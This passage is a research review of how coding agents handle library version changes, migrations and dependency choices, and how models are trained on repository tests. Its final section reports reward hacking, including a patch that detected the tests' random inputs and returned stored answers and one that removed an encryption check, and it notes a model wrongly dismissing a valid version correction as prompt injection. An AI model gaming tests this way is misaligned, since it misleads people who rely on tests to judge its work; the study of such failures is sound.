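Claude 3.7 and o3-mini are models of early 2025, so these two failures show how the problem arises, not how often it arises today.

### Early tests

Several benchmarks from 2024 were designed to measure the problem. VersiCode covered many libraries but mostly compared the text of a model's answer with the expected text, without running the code. CodeUpdateArena ran the code but used invented changes to library functions, since its purpose was to test whether researchers could teach a model a new fact. *GitChameleon* (2024) used 116 problems based on real changes to 11 Python libraries and ran the code to test it. According to *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), GPT-4o solved only 39.9% of these problems with ten attempts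 at each.

Misra and colleagues expanded this to 328 problems from 26 libraries, deliberately using releases from 2014 to 2023, which most of the models would have seen in training. The best models of early 2025 still solved only 48 to 51% of the problems on the first attempt, so a training cutoff can't explain these failures. The models had seen the right version but could not reliably tell it apart from the others.

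A few hundred hand-picked problems are too few to show how accuracy changes from one release to the next. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) introduces another test that runs code under an older release, but LibEvoBench provides the most detailed measurements.

### How LibEvoBench works

Cipollone and colleagues tested 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. They chose the versions that public projects pin most often, and many of these versions are several years old. For each version, they compared the official documentation with the installed package and recorded which functions existed and what parameters each took. A function counted as present only if it appeared in both.

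The tracked functions fall into two groups. Stable functions have the same name and parameters in every version tested, while evolving functions appear, disappear or change parameters between versions. Depending on the library, 33 to 71% of the tracked functions were evolving.

From these records they made about 124,000 questions for three tasks:

- **API calling.** The model fills in a missing call in real code from a project that pins a known version.
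- **API identification.** The model reads a description of a function and supplies its name. One question asks which function in `scipy.fft` computes the inverse fast Hankel transform, and the answer is `ifht`.
- **Signature recall.** The model gets a function's name and a version number, and writes out the function's signature, which is its full list of parameters.

Thirteen models answered without tools and, in the main experiment, without reasoning before they answered. The table shows six of them, with scores averaged over all tasks and libraries:

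| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3 | 71.7 | 12.6 |

Every model did worse on functions that had changed. The difference was small for the oldest releases and grew toward the newest. Cipollone and colleagues also found this difference when they tested three models on identification and signature recall in Django, Transformers and the networking library aiohttp.

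They call the difference structural, a result of how training works and not of how capable a model is. The three sizes of Qwen3.5 support this, because accuracy declined in nearly the same way from old releases to new ones in all three. But the difference has shrunk a lot between generations, and it depends heavily on the task. Averaging the published results over the three libraries gives these differences between stable and evolving functions:

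| Task | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| API calling, with a description | 7.5 points | 3.7 points |
| API identification | 16.4 points | 4.9 points |
| Signature recall | 17.9 points | 10.9 points |

The difference in accuracy between stable and evolving functions is largest in signature recall, the task least like ordinary programming. Programmers rarely need to list every parameter of a function from memory, and most calls use only a few. In the calling task, which uses real code, GPT-5.5 was nearly as accurate on evolving PyTorch functions (89.0%) as on stable ones (90.4%). That task contained about five stable functions for every evolving one, so real code seems to rely mostly on the parts of a library that don't change. The models of late 2026 are newer than those tested and may have narrowed the differences further.

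### Why the newest releases are hardest

Models do badly on new releases partly because those came out after the training cutoff. For models whose cutoff fell within the range of releases, accuracy on evolving functions had already dropped by 4.8 points across the releases before the cutoff, and it dropped by another 8.3 points after it.

But GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have cutoffs later than every release in the test, and they too did worse on changed functions in newer releases. Cipollone and colleagues attribute this to less code using the newer releases when the models were trained. That fits how models learn, but the experiment did not test it by varying the amount of code. If they are right, training models more often would only move the problem to later releases, because the latest release will always have the least code using it.

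### What naming the version did

In the calling task, each question came in several forms with increasing amounts of help, starting with only the surrounding code. Adding a description of the missing function raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Adding the exact version as well brought no clear gain for any family of models. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that models are largely "version-oblivious".

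The description showed the model what the missing call should do, which the surrounding code often leaves unclear. It was at most 600 characters from the opening summary of the documentation, and the researchers had removed the function's name, its list of parameters and any mention of a version. Because it didn't explain how the function works in a particular release, the gain from adding it doesn't show that reading the manual helps.

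The lack of improvement from giving models the version number is also weaker evidence than it seems, because this form of the task graded only the function's name. If a new version changed a function's parameters but not its name, knowing the version could not improve the answer. Models also rarely chose names from the wrong version, which made up at most about 2.5% of answers on evolving functions, and usually far less. Most wrong answers named either a different function from the right version or one that had never existed in the library.

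A version number should matter more for parameters, but the experiment can't show whether it does, because every question about parameters included the version. Naming the version settles v in the earlier formula, but it only helps if the model has learned what that version offers. The signature task suggests that models have learned this imperfectly. Cipollone and colleagues report that, for functions whose signatures had changed, roughly 6 to 14% of the parameters models wrote belonged to a different version. For GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 3.7 to 6.8%, depending on the library. When models only had to complete a call in real code, it was below 3% for every model.

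### How the score works

Cipollone and colleagues combine their results into a Software Evolution Understanding Score (SEUS). For a given library, task and version v, let S be the score on stable functions and E the score on evolving ones. The harmonic mean of the two is

B = 2SE / (S + E)

The final score averages B over the versions, subtracts two penalties, and averages the result over all libraries and tasks:

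SEUS = average of [mean of B − 0.5 × SD(E) − 0.5 × A]

SD(E) is the standard deviation of a model's accuracy on evolving functions (E) across versions. A is the percentage of its answers on those functions that are anachronistic.

GPT-5.4 averaged 92.0 on stable functions and 86.4 on evolving ones, so

B ≈ 2 × 92.0 × 86.4 / (92.0 + 86.4) ≈ 89.1

Its penalties, already multiplied by 0.5, were 2.0 for variation and 1.0 for anachronistic answers, which leaves 86.1, compared with the published score of 86.0. The difference comes from rounding and from using overall averages here, whereas the researchers calculate B separately for each version.

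The harmonic mean is supposed to stop a model from hiding poor results on evolving functions behind good results on stable ones. To see how strongly it does this, let M be the ordinary average of S and E, and d the difference between them. Then SE = M² − d²/4, and dividing by M gives

B = M − d² / (4M)

A model that scores 100 and 50 has an ordinary average of 75 and a harmonic mean of 66.7, which is 8.3 points lower. At the top of the ranking, the two averages are nearly the same. GPT-5.4's scores differ by only 5.6 points, so its harmonic mean is lower by 5.6² / (4 × 89.2), or less than a tenth of a point.

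The penalties have a slightly larger effect. GPT-5.5 scores 85.1, just below GPT-5.4, mainly because its accuracy varied more between releases. But when Cipollone and colleagues tried 25 combinations of weights for the penalties, including zero for both, the ranking of the models hardly changed. SEUS therefore mostly measures a model's overall knowledge of the libraries. The difference between a model's performance on stable and evolving functions measures the effect of version changes more directly.

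### More reasoning

Current coding agents usually reason before they act, so a test without reasoning could make them look worse than they are. Cipollone and colleagues repeated the PyTorch part with reasoning switched on for three models. The table shows how many points lower each model scored on evolving functions than on stable ones:

| Model | Oldest release | Newest release | Oldest, with reasoning | Newest, with reasoning |
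|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.5 | 24.8 | 5.2 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.5 | 20.2 | 5.5 | 17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6 | 11.5 | 4.7 | 10.9 |

Reasoning improved the scores and narrowed the difference by one to three points, but the difference still grew about as much from the oldest release to the newest as it did without reasoning. Giving models the version number raised their accuracy on evolving functions by 1.7 to 2.8 points with reasoning, slightly more than without it. This is roughly what one would expect, since reasoning can help a model rule out an implausible answer but can't recover a parameter name that the model never learned to connect with a release.

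### Would an agent look it up?

One objection to LibEvoBench is that an agent doesn't have to rely on its memory of a library. It can print a function's signature from the installed package, read the documentation, or run the code to see whether it fails.

Cipollone and colleagues reply that an agent writes many calls in one go and looks something up only when it notices a gap in its knowledge. If it doesn't know that a function has changed, it won't notice a gap. They also offered Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool on all 16,444 PyTorch questions that named the version, with reasoning switched on, and it never used the tool. However, the instructions may have discouraged it from searching, because they told it to output only the missing code. It also had no shell and no project to inspect.

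Results from a newer experiment are more mixed. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, asked Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 to build small features that would normally need a library, and recorded which version of the library the agent declared. In the runs where the agent added the expected library, it declared an outdated version 29% of the time. The experiment did not test whether the agent could write code for the version it chose.

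How often Opus declared an outdated version varied widely between package systems. It never did so for Python and JavaScript packages, mostly because it used installation commands that fetch the newest release. For Java packages, it checked the public registry before writing the version in 24 of 30 runs, and six runs ended with an outdated version. GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, has no command that fetches the newest release, and all 30 runs used outdated versions from memory. For example, Opus wrote version 4 of a standard component when version 7 was current.

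A strong agent does look things up, at least where the usual tools make it easy, so the reply from Cipollone and colleagues is too sweeping. But the GitHub Actions runs and the failed Django repair fit their description of an agent that relies on its memory because it gets no sign that its memory might be wrong.

The harm this does depends on what happens when the code runs. If a call uses a parameter that no longer exists, Python usually stops with an error, and an agent that runs its code will see it. Misra and colleagues showed models the error from one failed test and let them try again, which raised GPT-4.1 mini's success rate from 44% to 68%. Running the code would presumably expose many of the anachronistic parameters in LibEvoBench too.

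Other outdated code still runs. Since Python 3.9, a programmer can describe a list of whole numbers as `list[int]`, but Gu and colleagues found that models tended to write the older `typing.List[int]`. Such code causes no trouble until the library removes the old form, and then someone has to replace it. LibEvoBench also counts an answer as wrong if the model picks a different function from the one the original programmer used, even if both would work.

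The worst case is a function whose behavior changes while its name and parameters stay the same. The code runs but gives a wrong result, and neither an error message nor the signature would warn the agent. Changes of this kind were the least common in the problems that Misra and colleagues collected, while changes to parameters and attributes were the most common. If that holds more widely, the errors that agents are least likely to notice are also relatively rare. Cipollone and colleagues leave testing complete agents, with access to documentation and tests, to future work. Even the right documentation may not be enough, since Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, found that models sometimes kept using an outdated call after being given the new instructions.

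## What helps agents use the right version and upgrade old projects?

An agent can correct an outdated call without any change to its underlying model. It can read the library's documentation, inspect the installed package, compile or type-check the code, or run the tests. A type checker looks for values of the wrong kind, such as text where a function needs a number, without running the program. Each of these methods catches only some mistakes.

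### One changed function, four checks

PyTorch replaced its equation-solving function `torch.lstsq(B, A)` with `torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B)`, which takes the two matrices in the opposite order. Suppose each matrix holds a single number, with A = 2 and B = 6. The function should solve 2x = 6 and return 3. If an agent updates the name but keeps the old order, the function solves 6x = 2 and returns one third.

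| Mistake | Documentation | Installed package | Type checker | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old call, in a release that still accepts it | Names the replacement | Shows that the old function exists | Passes | Pass, with a warning |
| Old call, after its removal | Names the replacement | Contains only a stub | May pass | Fail |
| New name, old argument order | Gives the right order | Gives the right order | Passes | Fail only if one checks the answer |

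In the first row, the old call still returns the right answer. As Cipollone and colleagues warned, nothing prompts a lookup, so the call stays until a later upgrade breaks it. When PyTorch's developers removed the old function, they left a stub that only raises an error. A type checker may accept a call to the stub, but the first run fails with a message containing the new function's name.

Swapped arguments are the most dangerous of these mistakes because both arguments are matrices, so the types match and the code runs. The documentation and the installed package both give the right order, but an agent may see no reason to check them once the new name works. Unlike documentation from the web, the installed package always matches the version in use.

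### When the documentation contradicts the model's memory

Ashik and colleagues tested whether models follow documentation that conflicts with what they learned in training. They collected 270 changes to popular Python libraries, all released after December 2023, and chose 11 models with earlier training cutoffs. The changes covered 45 deprecated or removed functions, 128 modified ones and 97 new ones. For each change, a model had to write a short example that used the function correctly. It received either a brief description of the change or that description plus the official documentation. In another version of the test, the model also had to reason before answering and then check its answer.

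Another model judged whether each example contained at least an attempt to follow the change. The researchers then ran the examples that passed this check on the exact library version that introduced the change.

| What the model received | Tried to follow the change | Ran without an error, of those that tried |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 74.6% | 42.6% |
| Description and documentation | 92.9% | 66.4% |
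| The same, with reasoning and a self-check | 95.1% | 73.9% |

Documentation made the largest difference. Modified functions were the hardest. When the model had the documentation but no self-check, only 58.2% of the examples for these functions ran. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar function conflicts most with what the model has learned.

However, the models rarely went back to the old function outright. With the self-check, the 11 models gave 2,970 answers, and 195 of them did not follow the change. About 32 of these used only the old function and 24 mixed old and new, together less than 2% of all answers. In another 82, the model ignored the change. When asked to demonstrate NumPy's new function `unique_values`, GPT-4o mini called the older `np.unique` and used the new name only for a variable.

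Far more answers, 781, tried to follow the change and then crashed. Nearly half of these crashes had nothing to do with the change, and many were plain syntax errors. In 26.6%, the model used wrong parameters. For example, one answer passed a new SciPy function the rule name `genz-malek` instead of `genz-malik`. The models could not run their code and correct such errors. They were also old, and GPT-4o mini was the strongest of them. The study is therefore better evidence that documentation helps than that agents in late 2026 still follow their memory over the documentation.

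### Putting documentation where agents will read it

An agent also has to open the documentation. Vercel, the company behind Next.js, tested this with functions from Next.js 16 that were too new to be in the models' training data. In Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, a coding agent solved 53% of the tasks without documentation. Vercel then packaged the documentation as a skill, a set of instructions and files that an agent can open when it seems relevant. The score stayed at 53% because the agent didn't open the skill in 56% of cases.

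Telling the agent to use the skill raised the score to 79%, but the result depended on the wording of the instruction. In one task, the agent wrote a correct page but missed a necessary change to the project's settings when told to open the skill first. It made both changes when told to explore the project first.

The best method didn't rely on the agent choosing to look for the documentation. Vercel put an 8-kilobyte index of it in AGENTS.md, which the harness always loads, and stored the documentation for the project's own version alongside it. The agent then solved every task. The percentages suggest there were only 19 tasks, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the rise from 53% to 100% is too large to be chance. Gloaguen and colleagues saw no such benefit from general overviews of a repository, but documentation can describe functions newer than the model's training data, which the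 model can't work out from code that doesn't use them yet.

Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* covers more agents. In March 2026, 12 agents attempted 21 tasks each, averaging 64% without the bundled documentation and 88% with it. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 71% to 100%, and the weakest model, Kimi K2.5, from 19% to 52%. The scores with documentation may be too high, since the site describes them as showing "additional evals that passed" with documentation. If agents repeated only the tasks they had failed, a second attempt alone would have raised some scores.

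Documentation servers also supply current information by letting an agent search a library's documentation online, often through the Model Context Protocol. Nia, which sells such a service, reports that the service raised Claude Code's score on Vercel's tests from 58% to 80%, but an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

Next.js has since moved away from making documentation lookup optional for agents. The installed package now includes the documentation for its version, and the development server adds a warning to AGENTS.md that begins "This is NOT the Next.js you know". In release 16.3, the developers removed the documentation tools from their own server and retired the skills that covered the same material. They also rewrote some error messages to list possible fixes, each with a link to a page written for agents.

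The newest models may need this help less. In Nuxt's *AI Agent Evaluations*, a similar test for another web framework, eight of 11 current models solved 97 to 100% of the tasks. These scores don't show how much the models remembered and how much they looked up, but better documentation could raise them only slightly.

### Rewriting code by rule

Upgrading an old project means finding and changing all the code that uses a library in a way that no longer works. Engineers have long automated the repetitive part with codemods, programs that rewrite code according to fixed rules. A codemod parses the code into a syntax tree, in which each call, name and argument is a separate node. It then looks for a pattern in the tree, changes the matching nodes and turns the tree back into text. A recipe combines many such rules, such as all those needed to move a project to a framework's next major version.

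A codemod could handle the PyTorch change, including the reversed arguments. In `torch.lstsq(f(x, y), A)`, the syntax tree represents `f(x, y)` as one argument, so a rule can swap it with `A` correctly. A simple text replacement might split the line at the wrong comma.

But somebody has to write a rule for each change, and the rule covers only the forms its author thought of. A project might store the function under another name with `solve = torch.lstsq` and call `solve(B, A)` in another file. Other changes have no pattern to match. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents upgrading dependencies, gives an example from Gremlin, a language for querying databases. Since version 3.8.0 of the software behind Gremlin, adding 1 to the largest number that fits in 64 bits causes an overflow error. The query looks the same before and after the upgrade, and an engineer has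 to decide how the program should handle the error.

Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) describes a rule-based system that runs codemods in containers and opens a pull request in each affected repository. The system works well for raising version numbers, editing configuration files and replacing simple deprecated calls. Since mid-2024 it has produced about half of the company's pull requests.

Code with edge cases is much harder to migrate. According to Briefly's *QCon London 2026*, a digest of a conference talk, scripts cut the time to migrate 70% of Spotify's code from nearly a year to under a week, but edge cases in the other 30% often left migrations unfinished. Spotify built a coding agent called Honk to handle them, and by November 2025 the company had counted more than 1,500 pull requests from it. That number doesn't show how much of the difficult 30% Honk completed.

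### Upgrades that break the project's code

Luo and colleagues measured how well agents do when changing the version number is not enough. They started with 4,660 pull requests in which an update bot had raised a version and a person had then changed code or tests. They split each one into the version change, the person's repair and the changed tests, and kept it only if four conditions held:

- The original project passed its checks.
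- With the new version and the new tests but no repair, it failed.
- With the new version, the repair and the new tests, it passed.
- With the repair and the new tests but the old version, it failed.

The last condition prevents an agent from passing without doing the upgrade. The conditions left 203 tasks in five package systems. Agents had an hour for each task and could read documentation online but could not see the new tests.

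GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, did best, completing 49.3% of the tasks. The same model completed 48.8% in Codex but only 34.5% in Claude Code. There were 65 tasks that no agent completed. The benchmark leaves out every upgrade that a bot could finish alone, so these are not success rates for upgrades in general. The models are also a generation or more behind the best of late 2026.

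Agents relied more on the installed package and on tests than on documentation. In Copilot CLI, GPT-5.5 consulted documentation in only 18 of the 203 runs, but it inspected the installed library in 151 and ran a build or tests in 169. In Codex, the same model consulted documentation in 97 runs and completed one fewer task. The harnesses differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show that documentation is useless.

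The most common failure was an incomplete migration, which appeared in 36.5% of the 1,262 failed runs. In 31.5%, the upgraded program ran but gave the wrong result, and in 28.6% the agent had misdiagnosed the problem. Two models labeled the runs, with only moderate agreement, and a run could have several labels.

One incomplete migration involved a Go library for GitLab, a code-hosting service, that had changed its ID numbers from the type `int` to the larger `int64`. Go doesn't allow code to mix the two types, so the compiler flags the affected lines. In both Codex and Copilot CLI, GPT-5.5 updated some of the code but converted the numbers back to `int` in one helper function. The code compiled but failed the hidden tests, which expected `int64` from the helper too. The library's own migration guide allows converting back to `int`, so the tests rejected a solution that many developers would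 accept. If other hidden tests are equally strict, the 49.3% is too low.

Luo and colleagues also wrote a skill that directs agents to read the migration guide, update every affected part of the repository and test the result. With the skill, the number of completed tasks rose from 100 to about 115 in Copilot CLI (15.0%) and from 99 to about 105 in Codex (6.1%). Even with such a procedure, the project's tests can miss problems. Luo and colleagues cite an incident, reported by Spotify in September 2026, in which an automated dependency upgrade passed all the existing checks but failed after deployment and affected users.

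Agents can already complete nearly all of the easier upgrades. In *TimeMachine-bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 99% of the time on 100 Python projects affected by dependency updates. Sixty-four of these tasks were rated easy and only six hard. In the same runs, its edits scored 78% for precision, so even successful upgrades seem to have included unnecessary changes.

### Moving a whole project to different technology

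Some old projects need a new programming language or framework. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 such migrations of real open-source projects, including rewriting C code in Rust and replacing one build tool with another. Agents had 6 to 30 hours for each.

Tests alone can't grade this work. The program should behave the same afterwards as before, so an agent that returns the project unchanged passes every test. Hong and colleagues therefore check three things:

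1. A model compares the old and new code to see whether the old technology is really gone.
2. A fixed set of tests, averaging more than 6,000 per project, compares the new program's behaviour with the original's. One wrong result fails the run.
3. Six other coding agents each spend an hour looking for remaining differences. To count, a difference needs a test that passes on the original and fails on the new version.

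A run that passes the first two checks gets 40 points, plus 10 for each of the six agents that finds no difference. Eight models made 520 runs in total, but only 28 runs passed every check, and 13 of the 20 projects had no successful run. The best configuration, Claude Opus 5 with a high reasoning setting, averaged 47.0 points.

A benchmark based only on tests would have counted 30 runs as successes even though they kept the program's behaviour intact by not doing the migration. Much more often, runs did the migration but changed the program's behaviour. Of the 340 runs that replaced the old technology, 252 failed at least one fixed test, and the six agents then found differences in 60 of the remaining 88. But 58% of the 340 passed at least 99% of the fixed tests. An engineer might finish many of these migrations much faster than starting from scratch, although the last 1% can include the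 hardest cases.

*XStack* (2026) reports similar difficulty with 20 machine-learning projects. Its agents had the full source code and their own AI chip for testing, yet only 30 of 140 attempts passed. The automatic grader accepted 58 results, but judges rejected 28 of them. Claude Opus 5 was far ahead in this first phase, with 12 passes out of 20. A second phase guided agents towards the exact experiment under test and raised the total number of passes to 44.

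### Migrations with people in the loop

Agents can be useful to companies without finishing a migration alone. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes 39 migrations that three developers carried out over twelve months. One part of their system found the places to change, and a language model wrote edits. The developers submitted 595 changes containing 93,574 edits, and the model generated 74.45% of the changes and 69.46% of the edits. The developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier manual migrations.

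Google uses AI models for code migrations partly because rules based on syntax trees are hard to maintain, according to *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025). The model revises each change until the tests and other checks pass. People then review the code as they would any other, and add tests where none cover the changed lines. Google counts a migration as successful if AI saves at least half the total time, including review. Time saved is a more useful measure than the share of code a model wrote, but developers' estimates of it are less reliable than timed comparisons.

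This division of labour avoids two problems from the benchmarks. Finding the affected places doesn't depend on what the agent notices, and reviewers can accept a migration that is 99% right and fix the rest.

### Having a model write the search rules

*Prefactory* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) combines models and rules differently, to find handwritten code that does what an existing library function already does. For example, a data tool called Mage AI used its own loop to sort values into the bars of a histogram, and a developer later replaced the loop with NumPy's `np.histogram`. Searching for the library's name wouldn't have found the original loop, because it didn't mention NumPy.

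Prefactory has a model write detectors, which are small search programs. Some look for words such as "histogram" and "bucket". Others look for a structure in the syntax tree, such as a loop that calculates a position and updates a list there. The detectors then scan the project without calling the model. To rank the functions they find, Prefactory calculates

D = (M + U) × P

M is the number of matches, U is the number of different detectors that matched, and P is the share of the function's lines that matched. Structural detectors count double in both M and U. Suppose that in a 20-line function, a word detector matches three times and a structural detector matches once, and the four matches together cover five lines. Then M = 3 + 2 = 5, U = 1 + 2 = 3 and P = 5/20, so D = 2. The model rewrites up to ten of the highest-ranked functions. Another model-written program compares the old and new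 versions on generated inputs, and the project's tests run last.

Bouzenia and Pradel tested this on 100 replacements that developers had really made, in 61 Python projects:

| Method | Right file | Right function | Replacement passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rule-based tools | 11 | 8 | – |
| Codex | 35 | 32 | 22 |
| Prefactory | 75 | 56 | 40 |

Codex and Prefactory both used GPT-5 mini, a small model, so a stronger agent might do much better without detectors. The test also counted only the replacement the developer had made. When the researchers inspected ten other functions that Prefactory had ranked higher, six were real opportunities too.

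The detectors cost about three cents per project and library, and a scan takes 1.3 seconds, so a company could repeat the search after every change. The same approach might find outdated calls that a hand-written codemod misses, though Bouzenia and Pradel did not test library upgrades.

In their benchmark, projects' existing tests ran on average only 3% of the lines that the developers had changed, so passing those tests may show little. All 49 of Prefactory's proposed replacements passed the comparison on generated inputs, but nine failed additional tests written for the benchmark. Those nine involved just two libraries, one for Git and one for web requests, where a function's effects depend on files or servers outside the program.

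### Choosing versions for new dependencies

Agents also create future upgrade work when they add a dependency that is already out of date. In the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did this in 39% of runs, more often than Claude Opus 5.5. Their remedy is YUL, a program that the harness runs before the agent changes a list of dependencies. YUL looks up each package in the public registry and blocks the change if the version is outdated or the package doesn't exist. It then returns a message, which includes the latest version number if the version was outdated. With YUL, 39 of the 42 Opus runs and 52 of the 54 DeepSeek runs that had started with an outdated version ended on the latest one.

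DeepSeek sometimes questioned the correction because the version was newer than its training data. In 11 runs it flagged the correction as a possible prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants to mislead an agent. In one run it stated that "v7 doesn't exist", although version 7 was the current release. Opus never objected. Its harness, Claude Code, instructs the model to treat such messages as coming from the user, while DeepSeek's harness presented them as an error from the file-writing tool. Telling a model where a correction comes from evidently helps when the correction conflicts with what the model learned in training.

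The latest version isn't always the right one. Both agents deliberately chose old releases of the Kotlin language for a project that had to run on Java 7, a choice YUL's rule would forbid. Some teams also wait several days before adopting any new release.

Outdated versions matter most when they contain known security flaws. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests to popular GitHub projects. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with a publicly known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. Agents' changes fixed 826 vulnerable dependencies and introduced 924, while people's fixed 1,975 and introduced 659. People may have been doing different work, such as upgrading a package to remove a flaw, so these figures don't show that agents make worse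 choices on the same task.

It is also unclear how often agents add dependencies. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found new dependencies in only 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests from the same collection, whereas Singla and colleagues counted about 24,000 additions by agents. Either a few pull requests add many packages or the two studies count additions differently.

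A fixed version already existed for 86.6% of the vulnerable versions that agents chose, so a simple lookup would have prevented most of these choices. Correcting them later can take more work if it requires a new major version, because that is where developers usually make breaking changes. The nearest fix required one for 36.8% of the agents' vulnerable choices, compared with 12.9% of people's.

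## Can models be trained to learn tools, codebases and new versions?

A program like YUL can correct an agent's outdated version number, but the correction doesn't change the model, which may write the same number in its next session. A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and these normally stay fixed while people use it. A lasting improvement therefore requires either further training or a store of past experience outside the model. Further training has clearly made models better at working in repositories, but there is much less evidence that it can teach a large model one particular codebase or the latest release of a library.

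### Learning from tests

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own attempts. For a coding agent, each training task needs an environment, which *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes as an old version of a repository, an issue and hidden tests, as in SWE-bench. A common form of the training works like this:

1. The training system starts a container with the old code and gives the agent the issue.
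2. The agent attempts the task several times, each time from the same starting point.
3. The system runs the hidden tests on each result. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
4. The system compares each reward with the average for that task. It then adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write what it wrote in the better attempts and less likely to write what it wrote in the worse ones.
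5. The updated model moves on to other tasks.

If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Nobody has to label which commands were useful. A pointless command in a successful attempt gets the same credit as the edit that made it pass, but over many tasks the useful commands appear more often in successful attempts.

The model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts pass or all fail, because then no reward differs from the average. For an agent that solves a task with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both outcomes is

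1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is 99% when p is 0.5 but only 8% when p is 0.01, so developers look for tasks of medium difficulty. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, removed tasks that a reference model already solved reliably. The formula also suggests why very long jobs are hard to train on, since each attempt uses a lot of compute and nearly all of them fail.

### From a few thousand environments to 800,000

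In March 2025, Gu and colleagues wrote that existing collections contained only a few thousand tasks from at most a thousand repositories, all in Python. The main difficulty was getting arbitrary projects to run, which they suggested agents might be able to do.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *SWE-Universe*. They started with 33.3 million pull requests and kept about a million that included tests and were not too large. For each one, an agent set up the project and wrote a script that had to fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. Some scripts did so by searching the source files for the text of the fix without running anything, so the model behind the agent also checked each script for such tricks, and the system rejected any that used them. The agent succeeded with about three quarters of the candidates.

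Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) also published a large collection in *SWE-rebench V2*, and *daVinci-Env* (2026) introduces another, called OpenSWE.

| Collection | Tasks | Repositories | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical in March 2025 | A few thousand | Up to 1,000 | Python |
| SWE-Universe | 807,693 | 52,960 | Seven main groups, plus others |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 3,617 | 20 |
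| OpenSWE | 45,320 | 12,800 | Python |

Badertdinov and colleagues released more than 120,000 further tasks with descriptions generated from the pull requests. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) reports about 800,000 tasks, some made by planting bugs in working projects. Both this report and SWE-Universe come from Alibaba, so the two collections may overlap.

The supply of tasks has therefore grown more than a hundredfold in a year. *SWE-Next* (2026) points out that collecting them is still wasteful, because only a small fraction of real fixes become usable tasks and storing a separate environment for each repository takes a lot of space. It addresses this by reusing one environment for changes made around the same time.

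Most of these tasks also require just one change to one repository, and Chen and colleagues deliberately left out pull requests that touched many files. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) has larger tasks, with 10,159 environments in which an agent must rebuild a whole repository and the original project's tests check the result. But the agent builds the codebase from scratch and doesn't have to fit a change into an existing one.

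### What the training gained

Training has produced large gains on standard tests. Together AI, a cloud company, trained its model DeepSWE-Preview with reinforcement learning (the model is not to be confused with the DeepSWE benchmark). Chen and colleagues trained one model to imitate 500,000 successful attempts by another model, and trained a smaller one with reinforcement learning. SWE-bench Multilingual is a version of the SWE-bench benchmark that covers several programming languages.

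| Model | Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview | Reinforcement, 200 steps | Verified | 23% | 42% |
| Qwen3-Next | Imitation | Verified | 50.3% | over 61% |
| Qwen3-Next | Imitation | Multilingual | about 31% | over 46% |
| Qwen3-30B | Reinforcement | Multilingual | about 32% | 42.0% |

Chen and colleagues removed pull requests that overlapped with the benchmarks, so the models had not practised on the test questions. The skills also seem to carry over to other subjects. *daVinci-Env* reports gains of up to 12 points in mathematics and 5 points in science, with no loss of factual recall.

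All of these models started far below the 97% that the best model now scores on SWE-bench Verified, and the same amount of training would presumably improve a stronger model less. The results show that agents can learn general repository skills from tests, but not that they learn anything about a codebase they have never seen.

### When the tests reward the wrong thing

Suppose the training task is the Django username bug, and the hidden tests cover only the checker for English letters. Of eight attempts, two fix both checkers, two fix only the tested one, and four fail. The four passing attempts get the same reward, so training reinforces the incomplete fix as strongly as the complete one.

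*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often patches that pass the tests are still wrong. One public model had learned from 5,016 agent sessions, each selected because its patch passed the tests. Rajan took 873 patches that differed from the official fix and ran both versions on the same inputs. In 19.4% of cases, the results differed on an input that the issue describes. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a changed order of results, but a model judged 6.9% of the patches to be wrong. That figure could be anywhere from 6.4% to 10.5% when a second model's review is taken into account. One patch checked for the random numbers used in the tests and returned stored answers. Another removed a security check that required an encrypted connection.

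No person checked those judgments, and it isn't clear how much the wrong patches matter. Rajan cites an experiment on short Python problems in which training with leaky tests changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20 points. The effect could be larger in whole repositories, where an agent has many more ways to cheat.

Tests can also reject correct solutions. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen Team, found that unclear instructions or mismatched tests were especially common among tasks that no attempt had solved, so some tasks that look too hard are actually flawed. When the team filtered out bad tasks before training, scores improved on two of three benchmarks and stayed about the same on the third.

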